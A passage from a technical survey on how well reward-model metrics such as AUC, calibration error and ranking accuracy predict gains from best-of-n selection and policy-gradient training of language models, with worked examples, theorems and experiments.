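where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose 10% of the policy's outputs are correct. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones has an AUC of 0.90, and it levels off at 50% success. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct outputs and no incorrect ones has the same AUC and approaches 100%.

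Frick and colleagues used the 32 stored answers per prompt in their PPE benchmark to compute how often the highest-scored of K answers was correct, for every K from 1 to 32. On the MBPP-Plus programming tasks, this rate eventually fell as K grew for many reward models, as in the overrating example. They therefore reported both each model's peak rate and its rate at K = 32. If the rate at 32 is well below the peak, the reward model overrates some wrong answers.

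Two reward models in *SWE-RM* also ranked differently by AUC than by best-of-32 selection. On attempts by the stronger coding model, a reward model trained on attempts from several policies had an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.727 for one trained only on that coding model's own attempts. Selection solved 70.2% of the problems with the first reward model and 71.0% with the second. That difference is only four problems out of 500 and could well be noise, so the result shows only that the higher AUC did not bring better selection.

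An AUC measured against a mixture of wrong outputs is a weighted average of the AUCs against each type. In the overrating example it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is high even though the reward model fails completely on one type of error. The overall AUC can also be low when performance on particular types is good. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) reports overall AUCs of 0.49 to 0.58 in cases where direct tests on separate types of failure gave 0.94 to 0.99. A developer who can sort the wrong outputs by type can compute one AUC per type from the same scores.

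### Pairs from different prompts

A pooled AUC includes pairs whose outputs answer different prompts. Suppose a policy answers an easy prompt and a hard prompt ten times each.

| Prompt | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, scored 0.80 to 0.88 in steps of 0.01 | 1, scored 0.90 |
| Hard | 1, scored 0.10 | 9, scored 0.20 to 0.28 in steps of 0.01 |

The easy prompt has nine correct outputs and one incorrect one, and the hard prompt has one correct output and nine incorrect ones. Pairing every correct output with every incorrect one gives 100 pairs. The nine correct answers to the easy prompt all score higher than the nine incorrect answers to the hard one, so the correct output scores higher in 81 pairs. It scores lower in the other 19. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.81, but the within-prompt AUC is 0 because the reward model scores every incorrect answer above every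 correct answer to the same prompt.

All 81 wins come from the reward model scoring the easy prompt higher than the hard one. A group baseline removes that difference by subtracting 0.846 from each score on the easy prompt and 0.226 from each score on the hard one. The incorrect answer to the easy prompt is then at +0.054, above every correct answer to that prompt, and the correct answer to the hard prompt is at −0.126. Pooled AUC drops from 0.81 on the raw scores to about 0.25 on these advantages. PPO's value function has a similar effect if it accurately predicts how well each prompt will score.

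Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, split the pooled figure into two parts:

pooled AUC = w × within-prompt AUC + (1 − w) × cross-prompt AUC

Here w is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both outputs answer the same prompt, and the within-prompt AUC weights each prompt by its number of such pairs. In the two-prompt example w is 0.18, and it shrinks quickly as prompts are added. With equal numbers of outputs per prompt, w is at most 1 divided by the number of prompts.

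Shum and colleagues computed their AUC on 16,000 pooled attempts, 32 at each of 500 software problems. At most one pair in 500 compares two attempts at the same problem, so even if the within-problem AUC fell from 1 to 0, the pooled AUC would fall by no more than 0.002. The pooled AUC therefore barely reflects how well the reward model separates attempts at the same problem. The model must separate some of them, because choosing the attempt it scored highest out of 32 raised the weaker coding model's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0%.

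PPE's AUC is harder to classify. Frick and colleagues rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, then drew one ROC curve for all the prompts. On the two-prompt example, this gives an AUC of 0.09, close to the within-prompt value of 0. Rescaling removes differences in average level and range, but most of the pairs still compare outputs from different prompts, so the AUC can be below 1 even when the ranking within each prompt is perfect. Suppose one prompt has correct answers at 0.9 and 0.5 and an incorrect one at 0.4, while another has a correct answer at 1.0 and incorrect ones at 0.9 and 0.1. After rescaling, the correct answer at 0.5 becomes 0.20 and the incorrect answer at 0.9 becomes 0.89. This is the only one of the nine pairs in which the correct answer scores lower, so the AUC is 8/9.

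Studies of coding agents show how much differences in task difficulty can raise a pooled AUC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an agent that attempted two problems from the web framework Django ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt only by its problem's success rate has a pooled AUC of 0.90 and a within-problem AUC of 0.50. On a collection of 80,036 agent runs, a predictor of this kind had a pooled AUC of 0.945.

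Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified without using the success rates of the models they were testing. They scored each problem by how many of 16 other models had failed it. This score doesn't depend on the attempt, yet it reached a pooled AUC of 0.92, and 99.66% of the pairs used to compute that AUC compared attempts at different problems.

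Predictors that use the attempt itself can also get most of their pooled AUC from differences in problem difficulty. On 67,074 runs by a single coding model, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured pooled AUCs of 0.66 to 0.67 from the first two to twenty turns, while the within-problem AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructed a published method that uses a model's early internal signals to predict whether its answer will be correct. The reconstruction had an AUC of 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems. Reward models may well do better within problems, because they usually score the whole attempt and these predictors use only its beginning. On another collection of coding runs, the within-problem AUC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty.

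A reward model's scores can follow difficulty for ordinary reasons. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifier models and found that they accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, while their rejection of wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty. A reward model may also have learned to recognise hard questions, which helps it predict success but doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

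Pooling can reverse the order of two candidates, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out in a study of models that handle several kinds of media. Suppose another reward model scores the easy prompt's correct answers 0.3 and its incorrect answer 0.2, and the hard prompt's correct answer 0.9 and its incorrect answers 0.8. It ranks every within-prompt pair correctly, but its pooled AUC is 0.19. A developer who compared the two by pooled AUC would choose the original reward model, which has a pooled AUC of 0.81 but gets every within-prompt pair wrong.

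Pooled AUC is the right measure when the developer will apply a single threshold to outputs from many prompts, for instance to filter a dataset. Within-prompt AUC is the relevant measure for training with a group baseline. It requires several outputs per prompt, which the test by Nath and colleagues did not have.

### Calibration error

Some developers report a calibration error alongside the AUC because, unlike the AUC, it depends on the size of the scores. A reward model is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 70% of the outputs scored 0.7 are correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the developer sorts outputs into bins by score, takes the absolute difference between the average score and the share of correct outputs in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. Shum and colleagues used ten bins.

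Suppose 60 of 100 outputs fall in a bin with an average score of 0.85, and 75% of them are correct. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average score of 0.25, and 30% of them are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged and raise the ECE to 0.27.

A reward model can have a low ECE without separating good outputs from bad ones. If 60% of outputs are correct and every output gets 0.6, the ECE is zero and the AUC is 0.5. Pooling over prompts can also hide a failure to separate outputs for the same prompt. In the Django example, a score equal to each problem's success rate has a pooled AUC of 0.90 and an ECE of zero. But every attempt at a problem gets the same score, so subtracting a group baseline leaves no reward signal.

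An average over all outputs also gives little weight to the few with the highest scores. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) deals with this by computing the ECE on the outputs that best-of-n selects. In the example with the overrated wrong answers, the ECE of the best-of-32 picks would be about 0.91, because 81% of them score 1.0 and none of those is correct.

### The theoretical argument in SWE-RM

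Shum and colleagues argue in an appendix that AUC and calibration each control part of the error in a policy-gradient update. They compare the update that uses the reward model's score r with an ideal one that uses the true label c, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one:

actual update = E[ r ∇ log π ], ideal update = E[ c ∇ log π ]

Apart from ties, 1 − AUC is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the reward model misranks, and so the share whose updates point the wrong way. The size of the update also depends on the margins, so bad updates need not grow in proportion to 1 − AUC, contrary to their claim. In the example with the overrated outputs, only 10% of pairs are misranked, but the whole expected update in the one-logit policy points the wrong way.

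The claim also leaves out the baseline. Without one, training pushes up even an incorrect output that ranks below every correct one. With a group baseline, training pushes two of the five maths answers in the wrong direction, while 1 − AUC is one third. If the AUC is pooled across prompts, most of the pairs it counts never appear in the same training group. In the two-prompt example, 1 − AUC is 0.19, but the reward model misranks every pair that a group baseline would compare.

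The appendix states that if the reward model is calibrated, so that 70% of outputs scored 0.7 are correct and likewise at every other score, the actual and ideal updates are equal on average. The derivation replaces correctness, c, with its average at each score before multiplying by ∇ log π, which is valid only if c and ∇ log π are unrelated among outputs with the same score. They are usually related, because making correct outputs more likely moves the policy in a different direction from making incorrect ones more likely.

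A constant score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated when 60% of outputs are correct, but it gives an expected update of zero because the mean gap between its scores for correct and incorrect outputs is zero. The ideal reward has a mean gap of 1, which gives an expected update of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on the single logit.

According to the appendix, miscalibration also never reduces the variance of the update. Halving a calibrated score is a counterexample, because it makes the score miscalibrated and cuts the variance to a quarter. The team says the analysis extends to GRPO, but there halving all the scores makes almost no difference, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the change.

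Part of the calibration argument does hold within a single prompt. The push p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻) equals the covariance between score and label, E[rc] − E[r]E[c]. If the score is calibrated for that prompt, E[rc] equals E[r²] and E[c] equals E[r], which leaves

expected push = E[r²] − E[r]² = variance of r

A variance cannot be negative, so a score calibrated on one prompt never moves the single logit in the wrong direction. It moves the logit less than the ideal amount unless every score is 0 or 1, and not at all if all the scores are equal.

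The guarantee no longer holds when the developer measures calibration over many prompts, as Shum and colleagues did. Suppose a reward model scores ten outputs for each of two prompts, and every score is either 0.6 or 0.4.

| Prompt | Correct at 0.6 | Correct at 0.4 | Incorrect at 0.6 | Incorrect at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hard | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Across both prompts, six of the ten outputs scored 0.6 are correct, and so are four of the ten scored 0.4, which gives an ECE of zero and a pooled AUC of 0.60. But on each prompt, the incorrect outputs score 0.05 higher on average than the correct ones, so training would favour wrong answers.

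The AUC argument also holds within one prompt if the average winning and losing margins are the same size, M. The mean gap is then (2 × AUC − 1) × M, so the reward pushes the policy in the right direction whenever AUC is above 0.5, and for a given M it pushes harder as AUC rises. A developer can use the same scores and labels to check whether the margins are similar, or compute the mean gap for each prompt directly.

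## Theorems on ranking accuracy and policy-gradient training

The mean gap between the rewards of correct and incorrect outputs gives the direction of a policy-gradient update. A developer can't tell from it how long training will take to bring a useful improvement, or what the policy will look like after a long run. Most of the theorems on these two questions show that ranking accuracy alone guarantees little. Their proofs use simplified policies and exact gradients, so they establish that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

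### Reward variance and the speed of training

A policy learns slowly if its outputs all get nearly the same score from the reward model, even if the scores rank them perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread of scores with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's outputs to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn outputs.

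Take a policy with only two possible outputs. It writes the correct one with probability p, and the reward model scores the correct output r⁺ and the incorrect one r⁻. Then

reward variance = p(1 − p)(r⁺ − r⁻)²

The table shows three cases, all with an AUC of 1. Times are in arbitrary units and are for a policy with a single logit and no KL penalty.

| r⁺ and r⁻ | Starting p | Reward variance | Time to raise p by 0.25 |
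|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 243 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 1,260 |

Squeezing the scores together makes training 40 times slower. Starting from a policy that rarely writes the correct output slows training even more, despite keeping the good scores.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models that write one token at a time. They assume rewards between −1 and 1 and model training as gradient flow, in which the policy follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time t until the average reward on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount γ satisfies

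t ≥ C · V^(−1/3) / (L² J²)

where L is the maximum output length in tokens, J is the largest sensitivity of the policy's logits to its parameters during that time, and C depends on γ and the KL penalty. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for any reward measured on the outputs, including the true reward. Applied to the negative of the true reward, it also limits how fast a low-variance reward model can do damage.

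The main step of the proof shows that low reward variance makes the gradient small. The gradient of the average reward is the average of (reward − average reward) × ∇ log π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π. This bound holds however well the scores rank the outputs. Razin and colleagues also show that the higher-order derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

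The bound is too loose to predict the number of training steps. Between the first two rows of the table, the bound rises by a factor of 12, while the actual time rises by a factor of 40. With outputs of up to 1,000 tokens, the L² term alone divides the bound by a million. It is also only a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress.

Since accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, a reward model can have perfect accuracy and arbitrarily low variance. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by γ. They also construct a very inaccurate reward model with which training is fast. It scores one good output far above the rest and misorders all the other pairs, so with 1,000 possible outputs its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Training time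 is then inversely proportional to that output's starting probability, if the KL penalty is weak enough. This part of the analysis uses a tabular policy, in which every output has its own independent logit.

The more practical half of the theorem covers an accurate reward model whose scores are squeezed close together, because AUC cannot detect this problem on any set of outputs. The other half covers a reward model that misorders almost every pair. Nobody would deliberately build one, and a policy trained on it would end up with only one way of answering.

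A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose outputs A and B are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that writes A fairly often and almost never writes B learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that writes B fairly often and almost never writes A. This failure is easier to detect, because the second reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the first policy writes, so its AUC on those outputs is close to 0.5. Its AUC on another policy's outputs might not reveal the problem.

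### What normalising the rewards changes

Multiplying every score by c multiplies the reward variance by c², so comparing variances across reward models makes sense only when their scores are on a common scale. Subtracting a constant does not change the variance.

Dividing a reward model's scores by their overall standard deviation sets their total variance to 1, but that total includes differences between prompts. If those differences account for 90% of the variance, the average reward variance within a prompt is 0.1 after normalisation. A reward model that mostly tracks prompt difficulty can therefore have a high pooled AUC and a normal overall spread but provide a weak training signal.

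Scaling up the rewards does not really solve the problem of low variance, because it multiplies the sampling noise in the gradient by the same factor as the signal. With a fixed KL coefficient, multiplying the rewards by c also changes the optimum in the same way as dividing the coefficient by c. Razin and colleagues report that scaling didn't change the pattern in their preliminary experiments.

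GRPO instead rescales scores separately for each prompt, by dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the two-output policy, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same advantages as 0.9 and 0.1 whenever both outputs appear in a group. This rescaling removes the slowdown in the second row of the table but not in the third, where most groups contain no correct output. It also magnifies small score differences that are only noise.

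### Errors that slow training, do nothing or help

Reward variance treats all spread alike, whether it comes from correct scores or mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, look at individual mistakes and sort them into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. They analyse a single prompt and a linear softmax policy, in which each output y has a feature vector φ(y) and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters. Under gradient flow without a KL penalty,

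rate of change of y's logit = π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum runs over all other outputs z, and the advantage A(y) is y's reward minus the policy's current average reward.

Suppose the reward model scores an output below the average reward under the initial policy. Exact gradient ascent never lowers the average reward, so this output's advantage stays negative throughout training and the first term pushes its logit down. Only outputs with similar features and high rewards can push it back up. It therefore makes little difference whether a wrong answer scores slightly or far below the average. A low score for the best output does harm, however, because the policy needs to find that output.

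Errors on improbable outputs also matter little at first, because the formula multiplies each output's effect by its probability. Shang and colleagues compare training on the true reward with training on a reward that differs from it by at most Δ, and only on a set of outputs Z. The two policies stay within a total variation distance of ε up to time T if the starting probability of Z is at most

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

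where B is the length of the longest feature vector. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs.) With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the set may have a starting probability of about one in 2 million for T = 1, but only one in 50 billion for T = 2. The guarantee therefore runs out quickly as training continues.

The beneficial errors involve mediocre outputs. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy initially gives the best output a probability of 5%, the mediocre one 50% and the rest 45% in total, and that the features are orthonormal, so each output affects only its own logit. The average reward is 0, so the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8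 = 0.40, eight times as fast.

The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre output and then stalls. If the mediocre output has a probability of 99% and the best output has the other 1%, the average reward is 0.802, and the gap between their logits changes in the best output's favour at a rate of only 0.004.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output −1. The average reward starts at −0.9, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.095, and the mediocre output's logit falls at a rate of 0.05, so the policy moves directly toward the best output. The error lowers the initial reward variance from 0.82 to 0.19, so in this case the policy learns more slowly from the reward with the higher initial variance. Under that reward, the variance falls to 0.0004 once the policy has settled on the mediocre output.

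Shang and colleagues prove that the time lost in this way grows without bound as q, the best output's starting probability, shrinks. Training on the true reward takes at least on the order of q^(−14/13), while training with the mediocre output scored low takes at most on the order of q^(−1). The ratio of the two bounds grows very slowly, though, since q must fall by a factor of 10¹³ to raise it tenfold. The theorem's conditions are also strict, and with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 they require q to be below about one in a million. The team's simulations, however, also show the stall at a starting probability of 5%.

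The result is more relevant to AUC if the two rewards are swapped. Suppose the output scored 0.8 is wrong, and the reward model scores the correct output 1 and all other wrong outputs −1. The AUC is 1 because the correct output outscores every incorrect one, but the policy still stalls on the output scored 0.8. A reward model that gives generous partial credit to a common wrong answer can cause this stall even if it ranks every labelled pair correctly.

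Similarity between outputs can reverse these conclusions. If the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, making the mediocre one more likely also makes the best one more likely, and a low score for the mediocre output can keep the policy from converging to the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, rewarding the mediocre output may prevent the policy from improving beyond it. Since real answers share wording and reasoning steps, a developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether a given error will help training.

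### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues use the result about below-average scores to define harm-aware accuracy, which forgives some of them. Each test example has one preferred output y⁺ and one or more dispreferred outputs. The example counts as a success if

highest score among the dispreferred outputs < max{ score of y⁺, V̄ }

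where V̄ is the average score of a sample of the policy's own outputs to the same prompt. If V̄ is 0.6, a correct output at 0.4 and an incorrect one at 0.5 count as a success, because training pushes down any output that scores 0.5. If the incorrect output scores 0.7, the example is a failure.

Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy on the same examples, and its chance level is higher. Suppose the scores are random and half of them fall below V̄. The incorrect output in a pair then scores below V̄ half the time, and in another eighth of cases both outputs score above V̄ and the correct one scores higher. Random scores therefore reach 62.5% harm-aware accuracy, compared with 50% ordinary accuracy, so a reward model with 60% harm-aware accuracy would do worse than chance.

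The measure also doesn't account for what happens to the preferred output. In the example with V̄ = 0.6, training pushes both outputs down, the correct one further than the incorrect one. This does little harm if other correct outputs score above 0.6. But if the outputs above 0.6 are wrong and missing from the test set, training reinforces them and the measure doesn't detect it.

A second variant weights each example by the length-adjusted probability of its outputs under the policy, because errors on improbable outputs matter less. In the team's experiments, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but still weakly.

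### Errors that only optimisation reveals

The result about improbable outputs holds for a limited training time. With strong enough optimisation, rare errors can determine the outcome. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of reward minus KL penalty. As in the derivation of DPO, each output's probability is then proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is 1 divided by the KL coefficient. A larger β therefore means stronger optimisation. Suppose that, before training, 50% of a policy's outputs are correct and score 0, 49.9% are ordinary wrong outputs that score −1, and 0.1% are wrong outputs that score +1.

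| β | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Overrated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 77% | 1% | 23% |
| 10 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

The reward model's AUC on the starting policy's outputs is 0.998, and the mean gap is almost 1. Both figures are excellent. Moderate training works well, but at β = 10 nearly every answer is wrong. A test with 32 outputs per prompt would include an overrated output for only about 3% of prompts.

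Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the damage with an inequality. Let h be the true reward, r the reward model's score and ρ the distribution of the outputs used for testing. The regret is the shortfall, in true reward minus KL penalty, compared with training on h directly. They prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of (h − r) under ρ

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under an optimised policy to its probability under ρ, where the optimised policies are those trained on r, on h, or on any weighted average of the two. The proof uses the fact that the regret equals β/2 times a weighted average of the error variances under these policies. Each of these variances is at most the coverage factor times the error variance under ρ.

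If h is 0 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one, the error variance in the example is 0.004. At β = 3 the coverage factor is 37 and the bound is 0.22, compared with an actual regret of 0.06. At β = 10 the coverage factor is 978 and the bound is about 20, far above the actual regret of 1.6. The test error is the same in both cases, so it limits the loss only if the test outputs also cover what the trained policy will write.

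Coverage doesn't matter if the reward model is accurate on every possible output. *PoEM* (2026) notes that replacing a reward with one that is within ε of it everywhere changes any policy's value by at most ε. Training on the approximate reward therefore loses at most 2ε in value, because the values of the resulting policy and the best policy can each be off by up to ε. A test on a sample can't establish accuracy on every output, since it measures only average error on the sampled outputs.

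Assumptions about the reward model can partly replace coverage of individual outputs. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) considers rewards that are linear in d features. The squared error on any output is then at most D² times the average squared error under the reference policy, and a well-chosen reference policy makes D² roughly proportional to d. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. If D² were 4,096, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the test outputs would still allow an error of 0.64 on some other output. The bound also requires the true reward to be linear in those features, which nobody can check directly.

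A more practical approach is to label different outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose sampling from an "envelope", which gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any plausible optimised policy would give it. One way is to train a policy on the current reward model, sample from it, and accept its less likely outputs more often. In their simplified model, 100 distinct bad outputs have a combined starting probability of 0.001, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. With β = 10 and an overrating of 1, there is a 95% chance that after 71,000 labels from the starting policy, the trained policy would still write bad outputs at least 73% of the time. About 1,500 labels from the envelope would give a 95% chance of correcting all the bad outputs. The method assumes that the true reward is close to the current reward model, and the team acknowledges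 that developers usually can't verify this.

### What the simplified settings leave out

In a tabular policy, outputs are treated as unrelated. In a language model, raising the probability of one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. A phrase overrated by the reward model can therefore spread to many outputs that were rare under the policy, and a correct method can spread from one answer to another. The results on similar features show that this spread can make a beneficial reward error harmful. Single-prompt analyses also omit transfer between prompts, although the reward-variance bound covers training on many prompts.

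Exact gradients include every possible output, but real training uses a few samples per prompt. An output with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 60,000 groups of 16 samples. The best output in the theorem about mediocre answers is that rare, so real training would usually stay on the mediocre answer even longer than the theorem predicts. Sampling also delays harm from rare overrated outputs until the policy generates one.

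The results on coverage assume that training reaches its optimum, but developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts. The policy may stop improving before it reaches the reward model's worst errors, so these results can be too pessimistic for a short run. The reward-variance bound, in contrast, mainly concerns early training.

### When better ranking guarantees improvement

For best-of-n, perfect ranking is always optimal. Razin and colleagues give a one-line proof: if the reward model orders all outputs correctly, the highest-scored sample is also the truly best one. With n = 2, imperfect ranking comes with an exact guarantee too. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p and the within-prompt AUC is A, the selected output is correct when both samples are correct or when the correct one wins:

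success rate = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

The gain over a single sample is p(1 − p)(2A − 1), so a higher AUC on a prompt always means a larger gain on it. At p = 0.5, an AUC of 0.9 raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. To rank reward models by their average gain over many prompts, a developer should weight each prompt's AUC by p(1 − p). Weighting by the number of correct–incorrect pairs is equivalent when every prompt has the same number of outputs.

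In policy-gradient training with within-prompt ranks as rewards, the expected gradient on the single logit is exactly half the best-of-2 gain, so it also grows with the AUC. For the expected gradient to keep favoring better outputs, the AUC must stay above 0.5 on the current policy's outputs. An AUC measured on the starting policy therefore guarantees the correct expected direction only for the first step.

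For ordinary scores, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a condition based on correlation instead of ranking. Let c be the correlation between the reward model's score and the true reward over the starting policy's outputs, with c above zero. Let G be the rise in average score after training, in units of the score's standard deviation under the starting policy. The true reward then rises by at least

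( G − √((1 − c²) χ²) ) / c

of its own standard deviations. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policy: it is the average of (new probability / old probability)² over the starting policy's outputs, minus 1. The formula follows from splitting the score into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, whose average can move by at most √χ² of its own standard deviations.

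In the example with the rare overrated outputs, c is 0.992. At β = 3, the formula guarantees that the success rate rises by at least 40 percentage points, and it actually rises by 42. At β = 10, the score has risen much further, but χ² has grown from 2 to about 955 and the formula no longer guarantees any rise in the success rate. χ² is hard to estimate from samples of the starting policy because it depends most on outputs that were rare before training and became common afterwards.

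## Experiments that train against many reward models and score them with a simulated true reward

The theorems show that a reward model can rank outputs well and still train a policy badly, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers train one policy against each of several reward models and compare the policies' gains with the reward models' offline scores. Human judges would cost too much for dozens of runs, so researchers use a separate, strong reward model as the simulated true reward. It labels the better output in each test pair and scores the trained policies' outputs.

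The labels in such an experiment are exact, because the simulated true reward defines which response is better. Scoring also takes little enough compute that each training run can be repeated with different random seeds. However, the simulated reward is itself an imperfect measure of quality. Two of the studies below use ArmoRM, which picked the right answer in only 54% of the programming pairs in PPE, so a policy whose ArmoRM score rises a lot has not necessarily become better at programming. A reward model that makes the same errors as ArmoRM will also look better than it is, both in the offline test and after training.

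### From ranking accuracy to AUC

These experiments measure ranking accuracy rather than AUC, mostly because the simulated true reward gives each output a score instead of a yes-or-no label. Computing an AUC from these scores requires a cut-off above which outputs count as correct, and the result depends on where the cut-off is set. Suppose the true reward ranks five answers to one prompt from 1 to 5, and a reward model swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth. It orders eight of the ten pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 0.80. Its AUC is 0.75 if only the top answer counts as correct, 1 if the top two count, and 0.83 if the top three count.

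AUC ignores pairs of answers on the same side of the cut-off. If a prompt has five answers, the best and worst are split by all four possible cut-offs, while neighbours in the true ranking are split by only one, so across the cut-offs AUC gives less weight to mistakes between answers of similar quality than ranking accuracy does. This difference disappears when the true reward has only two values. Otherwise, a correlation between ranking accuracy and gain is indirect evidence about within-prompt AUC. It is no evidence about pooled AUC, because both outputs in a test pair answer the same prompt.

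### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. These combinations are not independent experiments, because they trained only ten policies with each method.

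They wanted to predict policy regret: how far a policy falls short of the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model, as a share of the range between the best and the worst such policy. Nobody can compute the best policy for a language model, so they used a substitute called the normalised drop ratio. With J for the average true reward,

ratio = (J(trained on the reward model) − J(start)) / (J(trained on the true reward) − J(start))

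If training on the true reward raises J from 1.0 to 3.0 and training on the reward model raises it to 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. It can exceed 1 if training on the imperfect reward model produces the better policy.

The team used 2,733 prompts from RewardBench. For best-of-n, they sampled 1,280 answers per prompt and scored them with all ten reward models. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO without a KL penalty.

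| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of accuracy with the ratio | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Average reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate of nine reward models. The score is 1 if that model produces the best policy, 1/2 if it produces the second best, and so on. A random pick would average 0.31, so accuracy helped, but the most accurate reward model often failed to produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues call the relationship between accuracy and policy performance weak and stress that reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different policies.

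The correlation also depended on the training settings. In a separate test with the same ten reward models, the Spearman correlation under PPO rose from 0.48 with no KL penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. A moderate penalty keeps the policy closer to its original outputs, which probably makes its behaviour easier to predict. But the average reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38 over the same range, so the best reward model became harder to identify. The main experiment used the same reward models, also without a penalty, and its correlation was 0.61 rather than 0.48, so a difference of 0.1 between two such correlations is weak evidence.

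Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let σ_r² be the variance of the true reward and σ² that of the noise. When optimisation raises the score by one point, the true reward then rises on average by

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

They computed the link between d and accuracy numerically, but it has a closed form. The true and the scored difference between two outputs have a correlation of √d, and two normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Hence

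d = sin²( π (accuracy − ½) )

If a reward model's errors are independent noise, an accuracy of 0.60 corresponds to a gain of 0.10 in true reward per point of score, an accuracy of 0.75 to a gain of 0.50, and an accuracy of 0.90 to a gain of 0.90. Accuracy would then be all a developer needed. In the best-of-n data, however, several reward models were far from the predicted curve. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward, strong selection hardly ever lowered it. When the model trained with 15% of labels flipped served as the true reward, it eventually fell for nearly every other reward model, including some with accuracy similar to those in the first case. Independent noise cannot explain this fall, because it implies that a higher score always means a higher expected true reward.

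### Which test outputs predict the gain

Wen and colleagues also varied the offline test while keeping the same ten reward models and the same policies. Under PPO, the test on the policy's own outputs predicted best, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for outputs from three other language models and 0.61 for RewardBench's original answers. This advantage is small, given a spread of about 0.04 between resampled test sets. Under best-of-n, the test on the policy's own outputs had the lowest correlation of the five, 0.64.

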